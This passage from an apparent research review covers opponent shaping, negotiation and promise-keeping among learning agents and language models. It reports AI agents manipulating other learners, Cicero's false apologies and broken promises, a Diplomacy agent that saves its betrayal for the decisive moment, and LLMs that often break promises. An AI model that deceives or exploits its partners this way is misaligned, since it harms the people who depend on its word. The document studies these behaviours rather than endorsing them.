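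But LOLA requires the partner's payoffs and learning rule, and usually its network weights. It also looks only one step ahead. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a later method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), that uses no explicit model of the opponent. M-FOS treats a series of episodes, with the opponent learning in between, as one long game, and learns from experience which behaviour earns the most reward over the series.

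### Returning good for good and harm for harm

Advantage Alignment aims for the same effect as LOLA without simulating the partner's update. It relies on the advantage of a move, which is how much better the move does than the agent's average in that situation. An ordinary policy gradient makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage, A¹, is positive. Duque and colleagues replace it with

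A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ) A²ₜ,

where the sum runs over all rounds k before t. The sum is positive if recent rounds have gone well for the agent and negative if they have gone badly. The partner's advantage, A²ₜ, measures whether the current round is good or bad for the partner. The discount factor γ makes older rounds count less, and β sets the weight of the whole term. For more than two players, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version that adds up the terms for all the other players.

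The effect of the extra term depends on the signs of its two factors:

| Recent rounds for the agent | Current move for the partner | Effect on the move | Duque and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | More likely | Cooperative |
| Good | Bad | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Bad | Good | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Bad | Bad | More likely | Spiteful |

The bidding game shows how this can outweigh the temptation to be greedy. Suppose both agents have so far been greedy half the time, which gives each an average of 4 points per round. Advantages count only the current round's payoff, β is 1 and γ is 0.9. Both agents showed restraint in the previous round, so the agent's advantage was 5 − 4 = 1, and the partner now shows restraint again. By the ordinary measure, greed is the better reply, with an advantage of 1.5 against 1 for restraint. The extra term raises restraint to 1 + 0.81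 × 1 = 1.81 and lowers greed to 1.5 − 0.81 × 1.5 = 0.29, so the agent learns to stay restrained.

If the partner had instead exploited the agent in the previous round, the agent's advantage in that round would have been −1.5. Restraint would then score −0.22 and greed 3.32, so the agent would learn to retaliate without a separate rule for punishment.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, because no move the agents use there has an advantage over the others. They present this as a guarantee of stability, but it applies to bad equilibria too. Two agents that always bid 5 are in equilibrium, and the extra term will not move them out of it. Training therefore has to reach cooperation before the agents settle into a greedy equilibrium.

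The choice of β also matters. In another experiment, seven agents ate apples that regrew only if other apples were nearby. With β at 0.5, agents in most runs ate as fast as they could. With β at 2, agents in most runs left enough apples for more to grow and did best as a group, but greedy outsiders could exploit them. With β at 1, the agents guarded their own bushes and ate with moderate restraint, and this policy did best in the tests with outsiders. Designers therefore still have to decide how much exploitation to risk for the sake of cooperation.

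### What the method assumes about the partner

The derivation assumes that the partner is learning to maximise its own expected return and that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return it can expect from that action. If β is 1 and restraint is worth one point more than greed, the partner will choose restraint about 2.7 times as often. Under these assumptions, the agent can make the partner choose restraint more often by making restraint more valuable to it.

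A program that always bids 5 meets neither assumption. Retaliation can't change its bids, so the agent can only limit its losses by taking 3 points per round instead of 2.5. A partner with a fixed standard of fairness could cause more trouble. If the retaliation violates that standard and the partner punishes it, as some of the agents built by Stastny and colleagues would, both sides may keep punishing each other.

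Training also requires the partner's advantages, and therefore its rewards. As with the prosocial reward in the contract game, these rewards are available in simulation but not in real negotiations. After training, the agent needs only its own observations. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to influence opponents through their beliefs, which matter more when information is hidden. The method could improve behaviour in small mixed-motive games but was fragile in more complex games with hidden roles.

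### Language models that retaliate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025). They first applied ordinary reinforcement learning to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three games. All the models became greedy, even though they had cooperated to some extent in the prisoner's dilemma before training.

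One of the games, Split No-Comm, closely resembles the bidding game. Two agents bid for hats, books and balls over ten rounds, with public values of 1 or 10 and the same rule for dividing items. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with Advantage Alignment in eight separate runs. They then tested it with scripted partners that always cooperated or always bid the maximum. The average payoffs per round were as follows:

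| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy script and greedy script | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Cooperative script and greedy script | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy script | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative script | 134.0 | 102.7 |

The trained agents lose almost nothing to a greedy partner. With each other, they reach about 86 per cent of the best possible total. Most of the shortfall comes from two of the eight runs, in which the agents ended up always acting greedily. If those two runs averaged 82.5, the other six averaged about 119 out of a possible 128.

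The last row shows the agents taking advantage of a partner that never retaliates, and the two greedy runs explain only part of this. Even if those runs scored 141.7 against the cooperative script, the other six must have averaged about 131 to the script's 114. The agents evidently cooperate because it benefits them, and it benefits them less when the partner never retaliates.

A second game, Trust-and-Split, is closer to real negotiation because the agents have private values and can talk. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Ten coins are worth 10 points each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The agents exchange messages and then bid for the coins at the same time. If both agents were completely honest and all the coins went to the one that values them more, each would earn an average of 50 points per round.

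Ordinary learners earned 27.5 each in this game. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards earned 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against a greedy learner, which earned 50.6. Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 with each other and lost only narrowly to greedy learners, earning 26.2 against 30.0. They can therefore cope with private values, but the game makes this much easier because both hands and both bids become public after every round. An agent soon finds out if its partner lied, whereas a company rarely learns what a deal was worth to the other side.

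Prompting a model with a description of tit-for-tat produced the right behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but not robust cooperation in either of the splitting games.

Piche and colleagues also ran a harder test of exploitability by freezing an agent and training a new opponent against it. When the frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the opponent began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split after about 50 training steps. The opponent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, had a similar result. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might have caught the false claim with more reasoning.

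When the frozen agents had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the new opponent learned to cooperate with them instead. This is stronger evidence than the result against the greedy script, because the opponent was free to look for weaknesses. It still gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

The training method does not reliably produce agents as good as its best ones. Without the extra term, the agent became greedy in every run. The agent played half of its training games against an older version of itself, and without these opponents its payoff in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, about what an always-greedy agent earns. Another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, began producing malformed output in all three runs when trained with the same settings.

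### Learning to exploit a predictable bargainer

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs no model of the partner's learning to exploit a partner that doesn't learn. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with programs that concede according to a timetable, a common design in automated negotiation. At time t, such a program demands the share

1 − (t/T)^(1/c)

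of its maximum payoff, where T is the deadline. If c is below 1, the program holds out until shortly before the deadline. If c is above 1, it makes most of its concessions early.

An opponent that knew this formula could calculate how long to wait. With a single issue, waiting until time t gets it a share of (t/T)^(1/c). If each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by d, the opponent should maximise (t/T)^(1/c) dᵗ, which gives t = −1/(c ln d). For a program that concedes at a steady rate (c = 1) and a 10 per cent loss per round (d = 0.9), the best time is between rounds 9 and 10. If delay doesn't reduce the deal's value, the opponent should wait until the deadline.

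Chang's agent had to discover this by trial and error. It negotiated over three divisible issues, worth 1, 2 and 3 points to it and 3, 2 and 1 to the program, with a deadline of 20 rounds and a one-point penalty for reaching no deal. The Nash bargaining solution gives each side 4 points. When delay did not reduce its score, the agent learned to make offers the program would refuse, and to settle after the program had lowered its demands. Its best version averaged 5.05 points out of 6 against a program that conceded steadily, leaving the program at most 2.9. Its talks ended after about 15 rounds on average, earlier than ideal, because random variation in its offers made waiting until the last moment risky.

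Programs that respond to their opponent's behaviour did better, but only if they took the opponent's values into account. Chang tested a simple form of tit-for-tat that matches the opponent's concessions on each issue. It measures concessions by its own values, so it concedes on the wrong issues and makes inefficient offers. Against this program, the agent moved towards a deal in which it kept the two issues it valued most, worth 5 points to the agent and 3 to the program. Another version estimates the opponent's values from its past offers, then makes each concession as attractive to the opponent as possible. Against this version, the agent learned to settle near the even split within four moves. Chang tried only one set of values, and only the agent could accept an offer, so the difference may not hold more generally.

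Chang also had two learning networks bargain with each other, one making offers and the other deciding whether to accept them. At first, the second network accepted almost any offer. Later in training it began to let some talks fail, even though both sides then lost a point, and the offers became more generous. In classical game theory, this is a non-credible threat, because a rational player should accept any deal that is better than none. Against a learner, refusing can still help, because it can improve later offers. The second network shaped its partner's behaviour this way, although its training rule was not designed to do that.

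### Shaping a learner against its own interests

The techniques that lead a partner towards cooperation can also be used to exploit it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to shape how another copy learned. The two played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updated its policy after each episode to increase its payoff within a single episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to increase its total payoff over all five, so it could learn to make moves that increased its payoff only after the opponent had adapted. The shaper's prompt also included how often each outcome had occurred.

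Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 per round each. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its opponent only 0.10, a tenth of the payoff from mutual defection. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply to a level that still kept the opponent cooperating. Finally, it slowly reduced its cooperation almost to nothing.

By that point the opponent could have earned more by defecting. It probably failed to learn this because it had come to cooperate so consistently that it rarely tried defecting. The researchers repeated the experiment with opponents that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, and all of them ended up with less than 0.10 per round. In the game of chicken, the shaper earned 2.98 and its opponent 1.01, whereas two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 each.

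Shaping does not always harm the opponent. Garcia Segura and colleagues also used a stag hunt, where cooperating is risky only because the other player might not cooperate. The shaper raised both players' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, they changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. The shaper then led its opponent to cooperate and cooperated in return, which gave the opponent 2.86 per round.

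Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, found that shapers trained only to increase their own rewards gained at the other player's expense in one game and benefited both players in another. In the Coin Game, players gain a point for any coin they collect but lose points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. The shaper earned 4.63 per episode while an ordinary learner lost 3.35. In a more complex game based on the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 22.44 and the ordinary learner 21.49, compared with 5.56 each when two ordinary learners trained together. Khan and colleagues caution that simple strategies are enough to shape opponents in the Coin Game, so shaping may be harder in other games than the first result suggests.

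These experiments suggest that companies face a risk whether or not their agents keep learning. A shaper can manipulate an agent that keeps learning from its negotiations, while opponents can study a frozen agent's fixed policy, as Chang's timetable programs did. Freezing an agent that already retaliates, as Piche and colleagues did, avoids the first risk and reduces the second. The risk to learning agents is also less certain outside the laboratory, because Garcia Segura and colleagues tested a single small model that chose between two actions and could not talk.

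In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) sought a safer way for agents to keep learning. Their method, DUOS, uses a separate network to determine how the agent's policy should change after each match. In the two-action games, the network receives only the agent's own payoff table and the agent's observations of the situations that arose, both players' actions and its own rewards. It has no access to the opponent's rewards, policy or learning rule. The researchers initially trained the network with a mixture of partners: 40 per cent were copies of the agent, 40 per cent were ordinary learners, and the rest were programs that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected.

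The researchers then trained opponents to exploit the agent, added them to the mixture and trained the network again, for six rounds in all. These opponents could see the agent's current policy before choosing their own, an advantage most real opponents would not have. DUOS had the best average score in tournaments across four two-action games and the Coin Game. It scored higher than established shaping methods, including some that could observe their opponents' policies or network weights. These games are much simpler than a negotiation with offers and private values, where the agent would also have to work out whether its partner had cooperated.

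## What happens when agents can break their agreements?

In Sunder and colleagues' contract game, a contract takes effect as soon as both agents accept it, whereas messages in the cheap-talk games are not binding. Many real agreements fall between the two, because the parties agree on what each will do but must then decide whether to do it. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied such agreements in the board game Diplomacy. They first had agents make binding agreements, then let some agents break them, and finally gave the other agents ways to respond.

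### Seven powers on one map

Each of the seven players in Diplomacy commands armies and fleets on a map of Europe before the First World War. A player wins by controlling a majority of the map's 34 supply centres. In every turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time.

In Diplomacy, units are equally strong, so an attack usually fails unless another unit supports it. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, give the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. Neither gets in, but if a unit in Picardy supports the red one, red takes Paris. The supporting unit can belong to a different player, so players constantly ask each other for help. The rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise to help.

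Diplomacy is zero-sum across all seven players (*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, 2025). A deal between the rice seller and buyer creates a gain without making anyone else worse off, whereas two Diplomacy players who strike a deal improve their chances at the expense of the other five. Those two players still have mixed motives toward each other, because each may do better by breaking the deal.

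### Learned moves and simulated deals

Kramár and colleagues took their agents from an earlier project, *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy* (2020), which had trained them for a version of the game without communication. They did not train the agents to negotiate. Each agent has a policy network, which chooses moves, and a value network, which estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. Both networks learned first from records of human games and then by reinforcement learning.

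A player can have 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of moves in a turn, too many for an agent to compare. Instead, the agent uses a procedure called sampled best response. It draws candidate moves from its policy, along with guesses about what the other players will do. The value network rates the position that would follow from each pairing of a candidate with a guess, and the agent plays the candidate with the highest average rating. During training, a new policy network learned to imitate the moves chosen this way, and the cycle then repeated with the better policy.

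Kramár and colleagues froze both networks and added a separate program for negotiation, which uses the networks to simulate what would happen under different deals. The agents therefore don't learn whom to trust or when to keep a promise. The researchers wrote those attitudes into each type of agent and measured how often each type won.

### Contracts as restrictions on moves

A contract between players i and j lasts one turn and is a pair of sets, (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), containing the moves that each player may still make in that turn. In one example, the red player may not move from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseilles, while the green player must move from Brest to Gascony.

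To predict what a player will do under a contract, an agent sets the probability of every forbidden move to zero and scales up the rest:

πᴿ(a) = π(a) / Σ π(a′) for moves a in R, and 0 for all others,

where the sum runs over the moves a′ in R. Suppose red's policy gives a probability of 0.5 to attacking, 0.3 to defending and 0.2 to retreating. If a contract rules out the attack, the probabilities of defending and retreating become 0.6 and 0.4.

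The researchers tested two communication protocols. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two players can make is a promise of peace. Neither may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. Each agent decides separately whether to propose peace to each of the others, and the contract takes effect only if both propose it. An agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract, and proposes peace if its own chance of winning is higher with it. Because there is only one possible contract, the agents don't need a rule for dividing the gains.

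The Propose-Choose protocol does involve such a division, because each contract specifies every move both players will make. Each agent first proposes a contract to each of the others. It then chooses one contract from those it has proposed or received, and two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one. Two agents can also signal that they would accept either of the contracts they proposed to each other, and if they prefer different ones, one is picked at random. Since an agent can have only one deal per turn, an agent that receives a greedy proposal will probably choose a better one from somebody else.

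Agents pick these contracts with the Nash bargaining solution. An agent samples possible moves for itself and its partner, keeps the ones that look promising for the pair, and scores every combination by the product of the two players' gains in win probability. Suppose the agent would win 10 per cent of the time without a deal, and its partner 20 per cent. Contract A would raise these figures to 16 and 22, and contract B would raise them to 13 and 25. The products of the gains are 6 × 2 = 12 for A and 3 × 5 = 15 for B, so the agent proposes B, even though A would give it a higher chance of winning.

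The disagreement payoff is harder to determine than in a two-party negotiation, because a player who turns down one deal can make another. If the partner in this example could reach 23 per cent by dealing with a third player, contract A would leave it worse off and contract B's score would fall to 3 × 2 = 6. The agents account for this by simulating the whole round of negotiations. They work out which deal each pair would make, raise each player's disagreement payoff to reflect its best alternative, and repeat the calculation with the new payoffs.

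### How much binding contracts help

Kramár and colleagues first made all contracts binding and mixed negotiating agents with silent ones that used the same networks. They ran 10,000 games for each mixture. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more potential partners.

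The ratio makes the benefit to the negotiators look larger than it is. If every game has one winner, a ratio of 2.49 with six negotiators means that each of them wins about 16 per cent of games and the silent agent about 6 per cent. Compared with an equal share of 14 per cent, each negotiator gains less than two percentage points, while the silent agent loses eight. If all seven negotiated, the average would again be 14 per cent.

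Propose-Choose probably did better because it lets two players plan a joint attack, whereas a peace contract only keeps them from attacking each other. Kramár and colleagues note that other contract types might make the Mutual Proposal protocol more valuable.

### When breaking a contract pays

Contracts are not binding in the real game, so the researchers next introduced agents that break them. Simple Deviators accept contracts and then choose their moves as if they had never agreed. Their partners still keep to the restrictions, so the deviators have more freedom than their partners do. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than honest negotiators.

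Conditional Deviators also take advantage of knowing what an honest partner will do. Each assumes its partner will keep the contract, compares its own best move within the contract with its best move overall, and breaks the contract if the second gives a better result. Suppose green has agreed to send an army away from its border with red. If red's best permitted move gives it an 18 per cent chance of winning and attacking the empty province gives it 24 per cent, red attacks. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

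Agents that can break a contract do so for even a slight gain, partly because they look only one turn ahead. They use a value network to estimate what happens after that, but it was trained on games without contracts, so its estimates don't include the reaction of a cheated partner. This omission doesn't hurt the agents when they play against honest negotiators, who never react to being cheated.

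### Shunning and punishing

Kramár and colleagues then built two types of agent that do react. Both negotiate honestly until a partner breaks a contract with them, then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game.

Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with any agent that breaks an agreement with them. This sharply reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators and reversed it in some mixtures of agents. When there were few Binary Negotiators, the deviators could still win more often, since losing one partner is a mild penalty when five others remain.

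Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the deviator lose. An ordinary agent i picks the move that maximises its own estimated chance of winning, Vᵢ. After a breach by player j, a Sanctioning Agent maximises

Vᵢ − αVⱼ.

If α were zero, the agent would ignore the breach, and if α were very large, it would aim only to harm the deviator. The researchers set α to 1, so a percentage point taken from the deviator counts as much as a point gained. Suppose one move would give the agent a 20 per cent chance of winning and the deviator 30, while another would give them 17 and 22. The first scores 20 − 30 = −10 and the second 17 − 22 = −5, so the agent chooses the second, giving up three points of its own to take eight from the deviator.

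When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents. Sanctioning Agents always keep their own contracts and behave exactly like ordinary negotiators until somebody breaks a contract, so the defence doesn't hurt their performance among honest players.

Breaches are unusually easy to detect in this game because every contract lists the permitted moves and everyone sees all the moves at the end of the turn. By contrast, a company whose supplier delivered late would have to find out whether the supplier had cheated or had bad luck, and would sometimes punish a supplier that hadn't cheated.

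### A deviator that waits

Conditional Deviators are easy to punish because they reveal early that they break contracts. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed the Learned Deviator, which chooses when to start breaking them, and tuned it against six Sanctioning Agents. It keeps all its contracts until the first turn in which breaking one would gain it enough and its partners are too weak to retaliate effectively. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

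It measures the gain by the difference between its best move overall and its best move within its contracts. It measures the threat of retaliation as

ψ = min(Vⱼ, 1 − Vᵢ − Vⱼ),

where Vᵢ is the deviator's own chance of winning after the breach and Vⱼ is that of its strongest contract partner. This is low in two situations. If the deviator's chance is 55 per cent and its strongest partner's is 10, ψ is 0.10, because the partner is too weak to do much damage. If the partner's chance is 40 per cent, only 5 per cent is left for everyone else and ψ is 0.05. That partner is already the deviator's one serious rival and would be attacking it soon in any case.

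The learning consisted of trying out a grid of thresholds for the gain and the threat, with more than 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds. The best settings produced an agent that rarely breaks its word:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Win rate compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
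| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

An advantage of 1.7 per cent is about two extra wins per thousand games. With 40,000 games, chance alone could shift the ratio by two or three per cent, and picking the best of many settings tends to favour lucky ones. The true advantage of these settings might therefore be close to zero. But the search covered only two thresholds, and a deviator that could also choose which partner to betray, or prepare its position in advance, might gain more. The result is therefore only a lower bound on how exploitable the Sanctioning Agents are.

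Kramár and colleagues conclude that sanctions make communication almost entirely truthful. This is correct if every contract counts equally, but a contract that decides the game matters more than a routine peace between distant neighbours, and the Learned Deviator breaks its contracts when most is at stake. It wins more than half of the games in which it breaks a contract, compared with about one in seven overall. Breaking contracts only partly explains those wins, because the agent waits until its partners are weak and would have won many of these games anyway.

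The high percentage is therefore less reassuring to a partner than it seems. An agent that has kept every contract for 80 turns has shown that it keeps contracts while breaking them is unprofitable, which is little help in predicting what it will do on turn 82. A partner would learn more by estimating what the other side could gain from a breach and whether anyone could still punish it, which are the same two quantities the deviator calculates. Kramár and colleagues observe that human Diplomacy players also often keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

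### Why the honest population is only nearly stable

In Duque and colleagues' bidding game, an agent benefits immediately from retaliating against a greedy partner, but in Diplomacy, punishing a deviator usually hurts the punisher too. If a Sanctioning Agent gives up three percentage points to take eight from a deviator, the other five players gain all eleven without helping to enforce the contract, so each of them would rather let someone else do the punishing.

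Punishing harms an agent's own results more when there are more deviators, because an agent with several partners to punish can put less effort into winning. When nobody breaks contracts, agents that would punish do no better or worse than agents that wouldn't. If the agents kept learning, some could therefore lose the tendency to punish without any immediate loss, and breaking contracts would become advantageous again. Sanctioning Agents could also learn to break contracts themselves at the right moment, as the Learned Deviator does.

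Kramár and colleagues examined these incentives and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, whereas the repeated prisoner's dilemma can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium. One difference is that a game of Diplomacy ends, and a breach shortly before the end leaves little time for punishment. The researchers suggest having the same agents meet over many games, so that a late betrayal has consequences in the next game, or adding reputation systems or something like a court. Agents could also learn to make commitments they can't reverse.

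### Cicero and promises in plain English

Contracts in a formal language leave no doubt about what an agent has promised. Also in 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta built Cicero, an agent that negotiates with people in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes how they entered it anonymously in 40 online games against 82 people. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, more than twice its opponents' 12.4 per cent, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

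Training by self-play alone would not have achieved this. An earlier agent that played at a superhuman level in two-player versions of the game did badly in games with several people, because it had not learned what human allies expect. Cicero therefore assumes that each player i wants to win but also tends to play as people do. It predicts the policy πᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

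Here uᵢ is the player's expected payoff given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ, τᵢ is a policy that imitates people in the same position after the same conversation, and D measures how far πᵢ is from τᵢ. A large λ keeps the prediction close to human habits, and a small one brings it closer to the best move. The payoff estimates came from reinforcement learning through self-play, in which the agents did not talk. The researchers thought simulating conversations would take too much computation, so they relied on the human data to capture the effects of conversation.

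A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games, writes Cicero's side of the conversation. Before each message, the planning program gives the model the moves currently planned for Cicero and the moves desired from the recipient. The model then writes a message that fits them. Filters remove messages that contradict the plan, make no sense or would lower Cicero's expected score.

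This design makes Cicero's promises honest when it makes them, but does not make Cicero keep them. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest plan when the turn ends. A good offer from Italy can therefore lead it to break a promise it made to Russia five minutes earlier. When choosing its final moves, Cicero gives some weight to what a person would do after the same conversation, but Bakhtin and colleagues kept this weight small so that Cicero could depart from human habits that would lead to a bad move. Cicero also has no model of how its messages affect its relationships later in the game, so it cannot consider the long-term harm of losing a partner's trust.

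The filters also led to a form of dishonesty, which Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes in *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned to attack a player, any honest message would have warned the victim, so the filters rejected every candidate message and Cicero went silent. If it still planned to work with that player, it often opened the next round of talks by apologising for not having seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it picked this up from people, who often say such things after a silence. Players tended to accept the excuse the first time. A check that compares messages with planned moves would not catch this excuse, because it is a false statement about the past.

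*AI Deception* (2023) disputes the description of Cicero as largely honest. It reports that Cicero broke promises, including a non-aggression agreement it made with Russia while playing as Austria, and that it pretended to one player to be a person with a girlfriend. The paper calls some of this deception premeditated. A broken promise in a transcript could be premeditated, but Cicero could also have changed its plan after making the promise. The partner is harmed in either case, so evidence that Cicero intends to keep its promises when it makes them would not settle whether it is safe to rely on.

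Examples also don't show how often Cicero breaks its word. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which between two and four people played against copies of Cicero. A program extracted the moves that players promised in their messages and compared them with the moves they made:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
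| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Only about half of the messages the program flagged were real breaches, and it missed about three in ten actual breaches. It also couldn't detect breaches of general promises, such as alliances. The figures therefore support little more than the conclusion that Cicero breaks specific promises no more often than people do. They also can't be compared with the Learned Deviator's rate of 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of contracts, because they are rates per message and most messages contain no promise.

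The players had the opposite impression. They suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of the messages they received from Cicero and in 7.1 per cent of those from other people. They knew that a computer was taking part, which may have made them more suspicious. They were also poor at spotting lies in general, and correctly identified five in the messages between people. They reported lying deliberately in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero, compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to each other.

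Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but apparently not by negotiating. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could communicate and four could not. The most useful kind of communication added 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, which is within the margin of error. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Kramár and colleagues' negotiators gained much more from their contracts, although the two studies measure success differently. One likely reason is that each partner in a binding contract knows exactly what the other will do, whereas Cicero treats a message only as evidence about what the sender might do.

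### Promises by general-purpose language models

Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave general-purpose language models a written description of the board and let them play without any. They followed the promises of four models from 2025, each playing as France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in the negotiations, and another judged whether the model's next moves fulfilled them. On average, the models broke between 35.2 per cent of their promises (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2 per cent (Kimi K2). The rate depended heavily on the kind of promise:

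| Promises broken (%) | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how their promises limit them strategically, and break the ones that would limit their freedom most. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern, because a promise of support requires the right order for the right unit in the right turn, while a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. The judges counted a failure to act as a breach, and in the researchers' main benchmark the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. The judging was also uncertain, since judges agreed 84 per cent of the time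 in a check on 50 messages, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

These rates are far higher than the 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of contracts that the Learned Deviator breaks, but the comparison is weak evidence about which agent is more honest. The Learned Deviator never breaks a contract by mistake, because its program can identify the permitted moves. The researchers also tuned it against opponents that punish every breach, whereas nobody had trained the language models to play against such opponents.

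Keeping promises may nevertheless have put OpenAI's o3 at a disadvantage. It stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew. When Duffy and colleagues removed all communication, o3's lead over Kimi K2 rose from 0.65 points, well within the range of chance, to 3.1. They suspect that friendly relations had made o3 reluctant to take territory from allies, but they didn't test this directly.

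Language models also depart from their stated plans in other games. In the sustainability game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents can announce what they will do next turn, including whom they will attack. They did something else 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent of the time with it. These figures include agents that threatened an attack and then held back, so not every departure was a betrayal. Giving the agents a memory of their neighbours made little difference to the overall rate. Kramár and colleagues' Sanctioning Agents also remember who cheated them, but they deter deviation by acting on that memory.

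## Can agents learn to bind themselves?

Kramár and colleagues' Sanctioning Agents punish others for breaking a contract, but they can act only after it is broken. Another approach is to let agents give up the option of breaking it. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to do this, starting with the prisoner's dilemma.

### From a dilemma to a bargain

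In their version, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 and −1 | −3 and 0 |
| Agent defects | 0 and −3 | −2 and −2 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating, whatever its partner does, so both defect and each gets −2. A commitment by one agent alone doesn't help, because if that agent irrevocably committed to cooperating, its partner would still earn more by defecting.

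Now suppose that before the game, both agents can sign a joint plan that takes effect only if both sign. If the plan is mutual cooperation, signing leads to −1 and refusing leads to −2. An agent that signs can't defect to get 0, but it doesn't risk −3 either, because the plan never binds one side alone.

Commitment removes the problem of trust, but the agents still have to bargain over how to divide the gain over mutual defection, which is now the disagreement payoff. If plans could include lotteries, an agent might propose that its partner always cooperate while it defects with probability q. The agent would get −1 + q and its partner −1 − 2q. The partner gains from signing as long as q is below 0.5, so a tough negotiator could push its own payoff up to almost −0.5. The Nash bargaining solution is q = 0, which gives each agent a gain of 1 point over mutual defection.

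### Propose, commit, act

Zhu and colleagues call their extended game a Markov Commitment Game. Each round has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. All the agents see the proposals, which together form a joint plan, and each decides whether to commit to it.
3. If everyone has committed, the environment carries out the plan. If anyone has refused, all the agents choose their actions freely.

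Unlike in Cao and colleagues' item-division game, even an agent that made a proposal can refuse the plan after seeing what the others offered.

Each agent has one policy for proposing, one for committing and one for acting when there is no deal. Its expected payoff is

V = E[ c Q(s, m) + (1 − c) Q(s, a) ],

where s is the situation, m the joint plan, a the actions the agents would choose freely, and Q the agent's estimate of its future return. The number c is 1 if everyone commits and 0 otherwise.

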